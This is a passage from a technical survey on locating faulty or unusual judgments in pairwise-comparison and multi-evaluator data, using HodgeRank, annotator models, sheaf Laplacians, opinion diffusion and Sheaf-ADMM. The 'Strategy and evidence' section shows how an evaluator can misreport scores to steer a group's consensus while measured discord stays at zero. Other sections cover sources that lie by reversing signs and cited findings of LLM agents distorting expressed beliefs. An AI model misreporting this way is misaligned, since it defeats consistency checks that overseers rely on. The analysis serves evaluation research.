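With equal weights and no noise, the faulty comparison has the largest residual, though others may tie with it. The residual behaves like an electric current that flows along the faulty comparison and returns through the rest of the graph, so no other comparison can carry more than the whole return flow. Another comparison ties with the faulty one only if every alternative path between the two items includes it. The largest residual therefore identifies the error exactly when two alternative paths connect the items without sharing a comparison. This condition fails if either item has only two comparisons, so an error in one of them looks like an error in the other.

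Least absolute deviations minimises the sum of the residuals' absolute values, whereas least squares minimises the sum of their squares. Jiang and colleagues propose it as a version of HodgeRank less sensitive to outliers. In this example, the correct scores for A, B, C and D are 3, 2, 1 and 0, but somebody recorded B as better than A by 3.

| Pair | Correct margin | Recorded margin | Least-squares residual | Least-absolute residual |
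|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | −3 | −2 | −4 |
| A over C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A over D | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| B over C | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| B over D | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| C over D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Least squares gives the largest residual to the faulty pair but still ranks B above A. Least absolute deviations recovers the correct scores and leaves the whole error on the faulty pair.

To see why, suppose an analyst moves the fitted gap between A and B by d towards the recorded margin. This reduces the error on the faulty pair by at most d. But the fitted gaps along each path from A to B through one other item must also change by at least d in total. There are n − 2 such paths, so the move adds at least (n − 2)d to the error on the other pairs, which is more than d when there are four or more items.

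On a lone cycle, each edge has only one detour, the rest of the cycle, so moving error off an edge can add as much absolute error to the detour as it removes from the edge. The total is the same whether any one edge carries the whole error or several share it, so the solution the software returns is not evidence of which judgment is wrong. Least absolute deviations therefore needs two separate detours to identify the faulty edge, as least squares does.

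Both methods can single out a correct judgment when several errors are consistent with each other. Suppose sources compare all four items, and the margins of A over B and A over C are both too high by c, while the margin of A over D is correct. Least absolute deviations raises A's score by c and leaves the entire residual on A against D, the only correct judgment about A. Least squares also puts its largest residual on that pair.

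Unequal weights can also make correct judgments look wrong. Suppose ten sources compare A with B and all make the same error c, while one source correctly judges each of the other two pairs in a triangle. Least squares leaves a residual of about 0.05c on A against B and 0.48c on each of the correctly judged pairs, because the fit follows the ten sources more closely.

*Evaluating Visual Properties via Robust HodgeRank* (2014) allows for random noise alongside a few large errors. It gives each comparison its own error term and uses a penalty to keep most of these terms at zero. As the analyst lowers the penalty, more comparisons acquire error terms, and the order in which they do so roughly ranks them from most to least suspect. *Exploring Outliers in Crowdsourced Ranking for QoE* (2017) notes that the penalty biases the scores and that the full list takes a lot of computation. It also lists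 human error, different test conditions and abnormal content among the causes of outliers, so a comparison at the top of the list may not be an annotator's mistake.

The harmonic part of HodgeRank is less useful for locating the fault because, as Jiang and colleagues note, it is generally nonzero on almost every edge. They suggest adding flows around triangles to make it nonzero on as few edges as possible, which tends to show a short cycle responsible for the inconsistency. The analyst still has to decide which comparison in that cycle to distrust.

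### Finding an unusual annotator

To trace a conflict to a person, an analyst must keep the record of who judged what. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation*, model the margin that one annotator gives to item i, shown on the left, over item j as

```
y_ij  =  (θ_i + δ_i)  −  (θ_j + δ_j)  +  γ  +  noise
```

Here θ_i is the item's common score, δ_i is the annotator's personal deviation from it, and γ is the annotator's bias towards the left-hand side. The fitting procedure starts from ordinary HodgeRank, with every δ and γ at zero, and gradually lets annotators have nonzero values. Annotators with large deviations and many comparisons tend to get nonzero values first. The procedure stops at the point where the model best predicts comparisons left out of the fit.

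In one experiment, 94 volunteers looked at pairs of faces from a set of 30 photographs and chose the older one, making 14,011 comparisons. The average error on held-out comparisons was 0.446, compared with 0.572 for HodgeRank. These are probably mean squared errors, with answers coded as 1 and −1, rather than shares of wrong answers. The same paper reports an error of 0.82 for HodgeRank on another dataset, and being wrong 82% of the time would be far worse than guessing.

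The improvement shows that some annotators consistently differ from the rest. It doesn't show who is right, because the test measures how well the model predicts each annotator's own answers. The common ranking placed a 46-year-old above a 51-year-old, and one annotator who deviated strongly from that ranking put the two in the correct order. Xu and colleagues call another annotator adversarial for largely reversing the common ranking, and recommend removing such people. But someone who thought the task was to pick the younger face would give the same answers. The analyst could recover that person's judgments by reversing the sign of their answers, as with the reversed-scale triangle.

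Position bias is easier to recognise as a fault. One volunteer chose the left-hand face 191 times and the right-hand face 9 times, which cannot reflect the faces if they were placed left or right at random. In an image-quality dataset, several annotators always clicked left. Xu and colleagues found that the platform selected the left button by default, so the interface was partly responsible.

The linear model can confuse a position bias with a personal preference. *From Social to Individuals* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) examined the ten annotators in the image-quality data whose preferences the model ranked as most distinctive, and found that nine had clicked one side almost every time. To reproduce an answer that never changes, the linear model must set the position bias γ to 1 or −1 and also cancel the common scores with a personal deviation. A Bradley–Terry version avoided this mistake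 because a large γ alone makes one answer almost certain, without a personal deviation.

People who make few comparisons are hard to assess. In a survey where 340 people compared 261 colleges, averaging about 26 comparisons each, the 2016 model singled out only seven people. Others had large estimated deviations but too little data to support them. In the original three-source example, each source gave only one answer. A personal deviation can fit a single answer perfectly, so the model has no basis for singling out any of the three.

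### Separating consensus from disagreement

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, propose a model for panels whose judges each make many comparisons. It gives judge k a Bradley–Terry score for every item i:

```
S_ki  =  γ_k μ_i  +  (structured disagreement)_ki
```

The consensus score μ_i is the average of all the judges' scores for the item. The sensitivity γ_k measures how strongly judge k responds to the consensus and is unrelated to position bias here. The last term covers disagreement that no change in sensitivity could explain. This disagreement must be orthogonal to the consensus to keep the terms distinct.

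Yu and colleagues illustrate the model with three answers to a coding problem. Answer A is correct but terse, B is polished but contains a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. A coding expert prefers A, while two general-purpose judges prefer B.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's scores | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Each generalist's scores | −0.5 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| Consensus | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Expert's disagreement | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
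| Each generalist's disagreement | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the analyst pools the judgments, A beats B only 31% of the time, and collecting more judgments makes the wrong conclusion, that B is better, look more certain. The new model preserves the expert's different ranking, but its consensus still puts B first. The expert's disagreement is twice as large as each generalist's, so removing the judge with the largest disagreement would remove the only one who noticed the bug.

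This model can represent two judges who are reliable on different subjects, unlike the Dawid–Skene model, which gives each annotator a set of error rates. In a simulation with six judges reliable on mathematics and three reliable on coding, it recovered the correct ranking in 48 of 50 runs. A model with only consensus and sensitivity did so in 35 runs, and a pooled Bradley–Terry model in none.

On real judgments from Chatbot Arena, the model predicted 65% of held-out comparisons correctly, against 58% for both simpler models. One judge, the language model GLM-4.5-Air, had unusually high sensitivity and disagreement. Yu and colleagues warn against treating high sensitivity alone as a sign of quality. The consensus is a plain average, so a judge with extreme scores also pulls it towards that judge's ranking.

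A large biased source can badly distort the model's rankings. Yu and colleagues added one that favoured a fixed group of items and supplied about as many comparisons as the rest of the panel combined. On the Chatbot Arena data, the correlation between the rankings before and after the addition was 0.17, compared with 0.03 for the pooled model. On their in-house dataset, it was −0.33 for both models. They describe the method as a diagnostic and say it cannot certify rankings when judges may be adversarial.

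### Finding the parts that agree

An analyst may also want to know whether a conflict is widespread or confined to one part of a network. Robinson (2020), in *Assignments to sheaves of pseudometric spaces*, measures this using only a distance between possible data, so the stalks need not be vector spaces. Each source and each overlap between sources has a value. The consistency radius is the largest distance between the value on an overlap and the value a restriction map sends there from a source. It is zero exactly when the data form a global section. If no restriction map increases distances, every global section differs from the data somewhere by at least half the radius.

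The radius is a single number for the whole network, so Robinson also calculates it for parts of it. The consistency filtration lists the largest parts whose radius is below a chosen tolerance, and shows how the list changes as the tolerance rises. If four evaluators score the same response, and the analyst chooses the values on overlaps that minimize the radius, the radius of any group of evaluators is half the gap between its highest and lowest scores.

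| Tolerance | Scores 60, 62, 65, 90 | Scores 60, 70, 80, 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60, 62 and 65 together; 90 alone | all separate |
| 6 | 60, 62 and 65 together; 90 alone | each neighbouring pair |
| 11 | 60, 62 and 65 together; 90 alone | 60, 70 and 80; 70, 80 and 90 |
| 16 | all together | all together |

Both sets of scores have a radius of 15. In the first, one evaluator stays separate from the others over a wide range of tolerances, while in the second the disagreement is spread evenly. Robinson proves that small changes in the data cause only small changes in the filtration, so moderate noise shouldn't affect this difference much.

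The same idea could improve the obstruction locus, which ignores how far apart two rankings are. If distance is the number of shared pairs that the rankings order differently, a low tolerance removes small conflicts and leaves large ones. The original three-source example would still have a radius of zero on the source graph.

In *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves*, Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman (2024) suggest using language models to rate the consistency of pairs of claims and sheaves to check the whole collection. They tested only the ratings, with two versions of ChatGPT that are now old. One example had three claims: the earth is flat, the earth has a blue sky, and flat planets have red skies. The models gave the first and third claims a lower consistency rating than the other pairs, and Huntsman and colleagues traced the inconsistency to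 that pair. But any two of the claims can be true together, so dropping any one removes the contradiction. The low rating therefore doesn't show which claim is false.

### Comparing sources with a reference

In *Relative Obstructions and Spectral Diagnostics for Sheaves on Cell Complexes*, Yokoyama (2026) adds a fixed reference to a sheaf, with a linear map from every stalk to the reference. Geometrically, this adds a new vertex joined to all the others. The method then finds the classes in H¹ that the map sends to zero, which are the kinds of cycle the reference cannot detect.

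Suppose eight items are compared in a ring, and each comparison has one margin for accuracy and one for style. H¹ then has dimension 2, with one dimension for cycles in accuracy and one for cycles in style. A reference that records only accuracy misses every cycle in style, while one that records both qualities misses no cycles. The sheaf is the same in both cases, so its Laplacians cannot distinguish the two references.

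This result describes what a reference could detect and doesn't depend on the judgments the sources gave. Yokoyama also defines a score for locating inconsistency on individual edges, but reports no test of it and says the paper's ring-shaped examples are poorly suited to testing it.

The extra vertex is more useful for finding faults if the analyst knows the correct answer and fixes the vertex at that value, because each source's mismatch with the vertex is then that source's own error. Yokoyama's method leaves the vertex's value free, so it doesn't measure these errors.

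### What would settle the question?

An unusual judgment may be a mistake, a minority view or the only correct answer, and all three can produce the same numbers. In the coding example, the scores would be identical if the lone judge were a novice and the other two were experts. Better algebra cannot distinguish these cases, so the analyst needs other evidence.

Repeating the judgment helps identify slips. If a source errs at random 10% of the time, the chance of three wrong answers in a row is one in a thousand. But a source may give the same answer each time because it consistently misunderstands the question, and a language model may return the same output each time. Swapping the items' positions tests for position bias, and rewording the question tests for a misreading.

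An analyst can use gold items, whose correct answers are known, to tell a better-informed source from a mistaken one. For example, the analyst can compare judgments of people's ages from their faces with their true ages, or run code to see whether it fails. Gold items should test the same skill as the disputed judgment, since a judge who recognises good prose may still miss a bug. On matters of taste there may be no correct answer, and a stable difference is then better treated as a minority view.

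New comparisons help most when they create other separate paths between the items in each suspect pair. Suppose sources compare four items in a ring, A to B to C to D and back to A, and the judgment of A against B is wrong by c. The table shows the size of each residual as the analyst adds correct comparisons across the ring.

| Comparisons | A–B | B–C | C–D | D–A | A–C | B–D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
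| Ring only | c/4 | c/4 | c/4 | c/4 | – | – |
| Ring and A–C | 3c/8 | 3c/8 | c/8 | c/8 | c/4 | – |
| Ring, A–C and B–D | c/2 | c/4 | 0 | c/4 | c/4 | c/4 |

The first new comparison narrows the possibly faulty pairs to two, and the second leaves only the faulty one. Ideally, the new judgments come from sources unlikely to share the original error, because matching errors can make a correct judgment look like the outlier. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* shows that choosing each new pair after seeing earlier answers changes the distribution of the fitted scores, so the noise formula above no longer holds exactly in that case.

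## What happens when evaluators or subagents adjust to one another?

So far the judgments have stayed fixed while an analyst compared them. But evaluators who discuss a case may revise their scores, and so may AI agents that exchange messages. By the time the analyst looks for a conflict, it may have moved or no longer be visible.

Hansen and Ghrist (2020), in *Opinion Dynamics on Discourse Sheaves*, model how sources adjust to one another with a cellular sheaf on the source graph. A source's stalk holds its private opinions, one number per topic, positive if favourable and negative if not. An edge's stalk holds the topics that two sources discuss, and the restriction maps turn each source's private opinions into the opinions it expresses on those topics. The discussed topics can differ from the private ones. For example, two people deciding whether to eat at a nearby pub may have no settled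 opinion of the pub, but can express views based on one's liking for sandwiches and the other's dislike of walking. A source can also exaggerate, or lie by reversing a sign, and can do so with only some of its neighbours.

Opinions then change by sheaf diffusion:

```
dx/dt  =  −αLx
```

Here L is the sheaf Laplacian and α is a positive constant that sets the speed. Each source shifts its opinions so that what it expresses moves towards what its neighbours express. The part of x along an eigenvector of L with eigenvalue λ decays as e^(−αλt), so only the part in H⁰, where λ = 0, remains. The opinions therefore converge to the orthogonal projection of their starting values onto H⁰, which is the nearest set of opinions whose expressed versions all agree.

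If everyone discusses every topic openly and the graph is connected, their opinions converge to the average of the starting opinions. On the reversed-scale triangle, H⁰ contains only zero, so the disagreement disappears because every evaluator's opinion converges to zero, which means having no opinion.

### Agreement on a sum

Suppose two evaluators each score a response privately on helpfulness and harmlessness, but discuss only the sum of their own two scores. Both restriction maps are then the row (1, 1).

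| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1, start | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Evaluator 2, start | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Evaluator 1, end | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Evaluator 2, end | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

The sums differ by 2. They don't show which topic is responsible, so evaluator 1 lowers both of its scores equally, while evaluator 2 raises both of its own. They stop when the sums agree. The measured discord has fallen from 4 to 0, but the gap on harmlessness has grown from 1 to 2, and the evaluators now disagree about whether the response is harmful.

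Zero discord may therefore mean only that nobody expresses the disputed topic. If the evaluators had discussed both topics, they would have settled at (1.5, 0.5). The dimension of H⁰ is a partial warning of such hidden disagreement. Here it is 3, but full private agreement would leave only two free numbers, so the evaluators can disagree in one independent way without anyone noticing. An analyst can guard against this by recording scores before the discussion and asking about each topic separately.

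Some rules of expression create private disagreement where there was none. In an example from Hansen and Ghrist, two people like a politician and two dislike him. The second pair are frank with each other but pretend to the first pair that they like him, so the opinions expressed in every conversation agree. If each lie reverses the sign of the speaker's opinion, diffusion always leaves the two pairs with equal and opposite opinions, or leaves all four neutral. Four people who all start with favourable opinions, of 3, 1, 1 and 1, end at 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5.

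### Evaluators who will not move

When some sources stay fixed, the others settle where the total squared mismatch is smallest. If evaluator 2 stays at (0, 1), evaluator 1 closes the whole gap by moving to (2, −1). In a connected group that discusses everything openly, a single member who never changes its opinion eventually brings everyone else to that opinion, even if it is wrong.

When two stubborn members hold different opinions, some discord remains, but not necessarily between those two members. In the earlier chain of eleven evaluators, if the ends stay fixed at 0 and 1, the scores settle into the same pattern as before, rising in steps of 0.1. The conflict is between the two ends, who never compare scores, but it appears as ten equal mismatches between neighbors, most of whom are trying to agree.

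*Selective Adaptation of Beliefs and Communication on Cellular Sheaves* allows a source to be stubborn on some topics and flexible on others. If evaluator 1 keeps only its harmlessness score fixed, the other three scores each move by 2/3, and the pair settle at (2.33, 0) and (0.67, 1.67). The paper also shows that H¹, which cannot otherwise detect disagreement in vertex data, becomes useful once some opinions are fixed. The mismatches that the fixed opinions cause define a class in the H¹ of a smaller sheaf, which contains only the free opinions. That class is zero exactly when the free opinions can cancel those mismatches and bring about full agreement.

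Reluctance is a milder version of stubbornness, in which each source is also pulled towards its starting opinion. If that pull is as strong as the pull of the discussion, the two evaluators' sums settle at 2.2 and 1.8, so part of the original conflict stays visible.

Under bounded confidence, sources ignore neighbours whose expressed opinions are too far from their own. Hansen and Ghrist prove that once opinions stop changing, the opinions any two neighbours express to each other either agree or differ by at least the threshold, which can make a conflict easier to locate. Suppose four evaluators start at 60, 62, 65 and 90, and each compares itself with all the others but ignores gaps of 10 or more. The first three settle at 62.3 and the fourth stays at 90.

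### Changing what is said

People who disagree sometimes keep their opinions and change how they talk. Hansen and Ghrist model this by holding x fixed and letting the restriction maps change:

```
dF_v/dt  =  −β (F_v x_v − F_u x_u) x_vᵀ
```

Here the maps on each edge converge, at a speed set by β, to the nearest maps under which the existing opinions agree. The two evaluators' maps, both initially (1, 1), become (0.4, 1) and (1, 1.2). Their opinions stay the same, but evaluator 1 now expresses only 40% of its view on helpfulness, evaluator 2 overstates its view on harmlessness by 20%, and both report a total of 1.2.

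When opinions are further apart, one side may start to lie. In another of their examples, two agents hold opinions of −4 and 1 on the same topic and at first express them honestly. If only the maps change, the first agent's falls from 1 to −0.18 and the second's to 0.71, so both express a mildly favourable 0.71. If opinions and maps change together at equal rates, the opinions end at about −3.88 and 0.75 and both agents express 0.56, so nearly all the adjustment is still in what they say.

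*Selective Adaptation of Beliefs and Communication on Cellular Sheaves* works out how the result depends on which evaluators can change how they express their opinions. For example, one evaluator holds two opinions, both equal to 1, and expresses their average. The first opinion is fixed. The other evaluator is flexible, holds a single opinion of −1 and expresses it honestly.

| Whose expression can change | Stubborn evaluator's free opinion | Flexible evaluator's opinion | What both express |
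|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.87 | −0.51 | −0.26 |
| Only the flexible evaluator's | −1.00 | −0.02 | about 0 |
| Only the stubborn evaluator's | 0.88 | −0.31 | −0.31 |

All four cases end with no discord, but the shared verdict is favourable in some and unfavourable in others. In the second and fourth, the stubborn evaluator ends up expressing its fixed favourable opinion as an unfavourable one.

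According to the paper, its conservation laws rule out empty agreement, in which opinions vanish or communication stops. The third case comes very close to both, since the flexible evaluator's opinion and the weight it gives that opinion each shrink to about 0.02. The laws keep opinions from vanishing only if they start out stronger than their expression, and keep expression from vanishing only if it starts out stronger than the opinions. Here the two start equal, so the laws don't prevent either from vanishing.

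The same paper proves a bound on how far private opinions can move when expression adapts much faster than opinion. For the two evaluators who discuss a sum, opinions move a total distance of at most about 0.004 if expression adapts 100 times as fast, compared with a distance of 1 if expression is fixed. Quick agreement after a discussion is therefore weak evidence that anyone was persuaded.

### Parts of one system

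The two evaluators could also be parts of a single AI system. Jan Kulveit considers this case in *Hierarchical Agency*, an essay written as a conversation with the language model Claude. He imagines an AI with one part that tracks helpfulness and another that tracks harmlessness, and asks how the whole changes as they interact. He argues that AI safety lacks a mathematical theory of agents made of other agents. Such a theory would need to use the same type of object at every level, be expressive enough for real situations such as conflicts between levels, and represent goals or beliefs.

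Sheaves partly meet the second requirement because they can describe systems whose parts see different things and need to agree only where their views overlap. *Asynchronous Nonlinear Sheaf Diffusion for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Zhao, Hanks and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two teams of three drones. Followers compare positions with their own leader, and the two leaders compare only velocities. The paper also proves that, under mild conditions, such a system still converges when its members update at different times, provided the delays have an upper limit.

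The first requirement is harder to meet because a global section is a list of compatible states, not another agent. Kulveit rejects a similar theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract. Sargsyan's pushforward does better here, since merging several sources gives another source. But the merged source contains only rankings that all its members accept, so it can never disagree with them, and a theory of hierarchical agency would need to allow such disagreement. An analyst could instead add a vertex for the whole system and let it disagree with its parts, but then the sheaf would not represent the system as made of those parts.

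### Negotiating a joint answer

Seely, Cupiał and Jones (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Coordination via Sheaf-ADMM*, built a working system along these lines and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML. It divides a problem among agents that each see too little to solve it. ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers, is a standard way to split an optimisation problem into parts. Each round has three steps:

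1. Every agent proposes the answer that best fits its own view, while staying close to the current compromise.
2. A few steps of sheaf diffusion, or a faster solver, move the proposals towards the nearest set that agrees on the overlaps.
3. Every agent adds the remaining difference between its proposal and the compromise to a running total, which shifts its next proposal.

The researchers trained the whole system, including the restriction maps, on problems with known answers. On Sudoku and mazes, they compared it with message-passing networks, whose agents have the same connections but learn their own rules for combining messages. On handwritten digits, they compared it with an ordinary image-recognition network.

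| Task | What each agent sees | Sheaf-ADMM | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | one row, column or box | 92.6% solved | 10.7% for a network of the same size, 34.7% for one four times as large |
| Mazes | 3 × 3 pixels | 99.8% solved | about the same for the best network |
| Digits | 3 × 3 pixels | 98.5% correct | 99.3% |
| Digits with a 16-pixel border added | 3 × 3 pixels | 86.3% correct | 11.4% |

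The Sudoku result is the strongest evidence for the method, because the competing networks had the same agents and connections. The border result is less specific to sheaves. Sheaf-ADMM can handle a larger image without modification because it applies the same small network to every patch, and a different patch-based system might also do well. Sakana AI, the company behind the work, reports that neighbouring agents in the maze task exchanged five numbers at a time, compared with 42 for the baseline.

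Accuracy depended on requiring neighbours to agree on only part of their states. When Seely and colleagues required agreement on entire states, accuracy fell to 64.2% on digits, 6.1% on Sudoku and zero on mazes. Chergui and colleagues likewise argue that it makes no sense to ask network-monitoring agents with different views to agree on everything.

The system also records where agents are still revising. In one large maze, the late revisions clustered around a fork in the path. This record is useful for finding a hard part of the problem, but the researchers didn't test whether it could find a faulty agent. Preference data may also lack a correct joint answer to train on.

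### Strategy and evidence

In all these models, sources change what they think or say to reduce mismatch. None misreports to influence the outcome, although this would be easy. Suppose evaluator 1, whose true scores sum to 3, wants the group to settle on 3. It can behave as if its scores were (5, 0). The two sides then settle halfway between 5 and 1, so the agreed sum is 3 and the measured discord is zero. *A Sheaf Framework for Strategic Multi-Agent Systems* proposes adding utilities and strategies to the stalks, but its example is a simulated battle rather than a group of evaluators. Seely and colleagues leave adversarial incentives to future work.

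There is also little evidence that people follow sheaf diffusion. Hansen and Ghrist themselves say that changing opinions this way is "perhaps not how real people engage in discourse".

Researchers studying language-model agents have mostly tested two older models of opinion change. In the DeGroot model, agents repeatedly average their neighbours' opinions. The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds a pull towards each agent's initial opinion, like the reluctance described above. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) found that DeepSeek V3 agents followed both models closely and Mistral Large agents fit them least well. However, the prompt in the Friedkin–Johnsen test invited agents to consider their initial beliefs, which may have produced some of the fit. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) describes earlier results as mixed.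 The models fit some small groups well, but in another study agents did not converge to the consensus that DeGroot predicts.

*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that some LLM families move outside the range of the group's initial opinions, which cannot happen in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. It can happen in sheaf diffusion, as when Evaluator 1's harmlessness score fell to −0.5 although the starting scores were 0 and 1. A discourse sheaf could therefore explain the reported behaviour, but so could a fixed internal preference that the initial answer didn't reveal, which is the explanation *Hidden Anchors* favours.

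Models do express beliefs in distorted ways, which restriction maps are meant to represent. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) assigned beliefs to models and compared them with what the models wrote. GPT models exaggerated in both directions, Llama shifted everything downwards and Claude amplified negative views. Only the GPT pattern fits a linear restriction map, which cannot add a constant or treat positive and negative opinions differently. When easily persuaded agents averaged messages like these, the distortions accumulated into a confident but wrong consensus. Agents anchored to their initial beliefs drifted much less.

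An analyst also cannot assume that models will converge. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) found that prompted agents could fail to agree even when the number of faulty agents was low enough for a known algorithm to guarantee agreement. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) warns that when agents do agree, the agreement may be a coincidence that disappears as they continue to revise their answers. A single round with no discord therefore does not show that a conflict is over.

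## Can the rules for comparing judgments be learned from data?

In the examples so far, the analyst chose the restriction maps. That is easy when a map only drops items that another source has not seen, but for real annotators the right maps are usually unknown. One annotator's "helpful" may include what another counts as "clear", and nobody has recorded how to convert between them. The analyst could estimate the maps from the annotators' scores, but would then be using the same scores both to set the rules for comparison and to detect disagreement.

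### Fitting maps to scores

Suppose annotators u and v score the same responses on several qualities. Let X_u be a matrix with one column for each response u scored, and define X_v in the same way. Di Nino, Barbarossa and Di Lorenzo (2025), in *Learning Sheaf Laplacian Optimizing Restriction Maps*, look for the maps that minimise the total mismatch:

```
sum over edges uv of  ‖F_u X_u − F_v X_v‖²
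```

The maps need a further condition, because setting them all to zero would make every mismatch zero, whatever the annotators' scores were. Di Nino and colleagues therefore require orthogonal maps, which can rotate or reflect a vector but can't change its length. They leave v's scores as they are and look for the orthogonal matrix F that minimizes the mismatch when applied to u's. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has the exact solution F = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of X_v X_uᵀ.

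This rules out zero maps but can still produce a false agreement when there is too little data. Suppose annotator 1 scores one response 3 for helpfulness and 1 for clarity, and a second response 1 for helpfulness and 2 for clarity. Annotator 2 gives the same scores, but the form swapped the two columns, so they are recorded as (1, 3) and (2, 1). The table shows the squared mismatch on each response under different maps.

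| Map applied to annotator 1's scores | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 |
| Rotation by 53° | 0 | 10 |
| Swap of the two columns | 0 | 0 |
| Zero maps for both annotators | 0 | 0 |

The rotation and the swap both fit the first response perfectly, so an analyst who had only that response couldn't choose between them. On the second response, the rotation does worse than no map at all. Testing the maps on responses left out of the fit therefore rules out the rotation. It doesn't rule out the zero maps, which pass every such test, so the analyst also needs the constraint.

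The same problem affects whole networks. If every annotator scores a single response and all their score vectors have the same length, the analyst can rotate the vectors to point in the same direction. They then match across every edge, however many annotators and loops there are. If each vector is a single number, reversing signs is enough. For example, the scores (1, 1, −1) had an energy of 8 on the ordinary triangle, and reversing evaluator 3's scale reduces it to 0.

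Unrestricted matrices overfit more easily than orthogonal maps. If two annotators score five qualities, and the first annotator's score vectors for five responses are linearly independent, some matrix will convert them exactly into the second annotator's scores. The fit can therefore fail only when the annotators share at least six responses. Orthogonal maps need less data but can be too strict. If a harsh annotator gives (1.5, 0.5) where another gives (3, 1), no orthogonal map can reduce the squared mismatch below 2.5, although the two differ only in how much of the scale they use.

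Di Nino and colleagues also learn the graph, by fitting every possible edge and keeping a chosen number with the smallest mismatches. This is reasonable for finding related signals, but it would discard the edges on which annotators disagree, so an analyst looking for conflicts should choose the graph before fitting.

On synthetic data, the fitted maps gave a lower total mismatch than a conventional method that compares the signals directly. This was bound to happen on the data used for fitting, because the permitted maps include one that leaves the signals unchanged.

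### Predictable is not the same as agreeing

Even a map that works on held-out responses may hide a real disagreement. Di Nino and colleagues show that, after alignment, the distance between two vertices depends on how strongly their data are correlated, not on whether the data were originally similar. Suppose one annotator likes long answers and another dislikes them equally strongly. A map that reverses the second annotator's scores would reduce the mismatch to zero on every response, including new ones.

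Two annotators' scores can differ in the same way whether they disagree or one of them has misread the scale. Changing the maps between their scores can remove the mismatch in either case, as speakers do in Hansen and Ghrist's model of changing expression. Held-out responses can show that the relationship between the annotators is stable, but not whether the map corrects a difference in notation or erases a difference in values. Telling which it does takes outside evidence, such as gold items.

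### Why maps must fit together around loops

Fitting each pair of annotators separately creates another problem. The two restriction maps on an edge combine into a transport, which carries one annotator's vector into the other's coordinates. Multiplying the transports in order around a loop gives the loop's holonomy, which was a change of sign on the reversed-scale triangle. Grover and Bourgerie (2026), in *Do Sheaf Neural Networks Use Holonomy?*, explain how holonomy limits global consistency when the transports are rotations. In a global section, each annotator's vector must match the next one's after transport, so a vector carried around a loop must return unchanged.

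Suppose three annotators each score two qualities, and the transport along each side of their triangle turns vectors by 10°. The holonomy around the triangle is then a 30° turn, which leaves only the zero vector unchanged, so H⁰ has dimension 0. If the turns cancelled, it would have dimension 2. With three qualities, a rotation always has an axis, and vectors along it would stay unchanged. Guadagnuolo, Borgi and colleagues (2026) note in *A Bochner–Weitzenböck Decomposition for Cellular Sheaf Laplacians, Curvature and Neural Sheaf Diffusion* that for orthogonal maps, H⁰ reaches its largest possible dimension exactly when the holonomy of every loop is the identity.

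Separately fitted rotations each contain some noise, so they will rarely cancel exactly. A small error on one edge could then make zero the only judgment on which all the annotators agree, even if their true rules are compatible.

Di Nino, D'Acunto and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Sheaf Learning of Consistent Connection Graphs*, avoid this by giving each vertex a single rotation O_i, called its frame, and building the transport between i and j as O_iᵀO_j. Around a triangle the frames cancel:

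```
(O₁ᵀO₂)(O₂ᵀO₃)(O₃ᵀO₁)  =  I
```

This also reduces the number of parameters. With 100 annotators and five qualities, the frames have 2,500 entries, while separate transports would have 250,000 by the paper's count. The fitting procedure includes a term that grows without limit as the nonzero eigenvalues of the Laplacian approach zero, which prevents the procedure from removing the mismatch by shrinking everything.

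Di Nino and colleagues check the learned frames by measuring the mismatch on a test set. In one simulation, with 36 vertices and three-dimensional stalks, the correct sheaf has an expected mismatch of 36 × 3 − 3 = 105. They treat a mismatch above or below this value as a sign of error. They could calculate the value because they had generated the data from a known model, whereas an analyst with real annotators would have to assume one.

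Giving each annotator a single frame is plausible if people use their own scales consistently, but it assumes that the comparison rules never conflict around a loop. It therefore cannot represent the reversed-scale triangle, where the fault was in the comparison between one pair of evaluators. It also doesn't prevent overfitting to a single response, because one possible choice of frames rotates every vector to point in the same direction.

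### Neural sheaf diffusion

A graph neural network makes predictions about the vertices of a graph. Each layer updates a vertex's features, a list of numbers describing it, using the features of its neighbours. Many such networks average neighbouring features. Over many layers, this makes the features of different vertices nearly identical, a problem called oversmoothing. Averaging also works badly on heterophilic graphs, in which neighbours tend to have different labels, because it reduces the differences the network uses to tell vertices apart.

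*Neural Sheaf Diffusion* (2022) addresses both problems by learning a sheaf as part of the network. Earlier sheaf networks used hand-made maps and had been tried only on toy problems. A layer of the new network computes

```
X′  =  X − σ( Δ (I ⊗ W₁) X W₂ )
```

Here X contains the features of all vertices, and Δ is the sheaf Laplacian, rescaled so that vertices with many neighbours don't dominate. The learned matrix W₁ mixes the coordinates within each stalk, and W₂ mixes the feature channels. The function σ acts on each number separately. Without W₁, W₂ and σ, the layer would take one step of the sheaf diffusion used earlier to model evaluators adjusting to one another.

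The restriction maps come from a small network Φ that looks at the features of both endpoints:

```
F_v  =  Φ(x_v, x_u)
```

All edges share the same Φ, so the number of parameters doesn't grow with the number of edges, and the network can produce a map for a pair that wasn't in its training data. Each layer calculates new maps from its current features.

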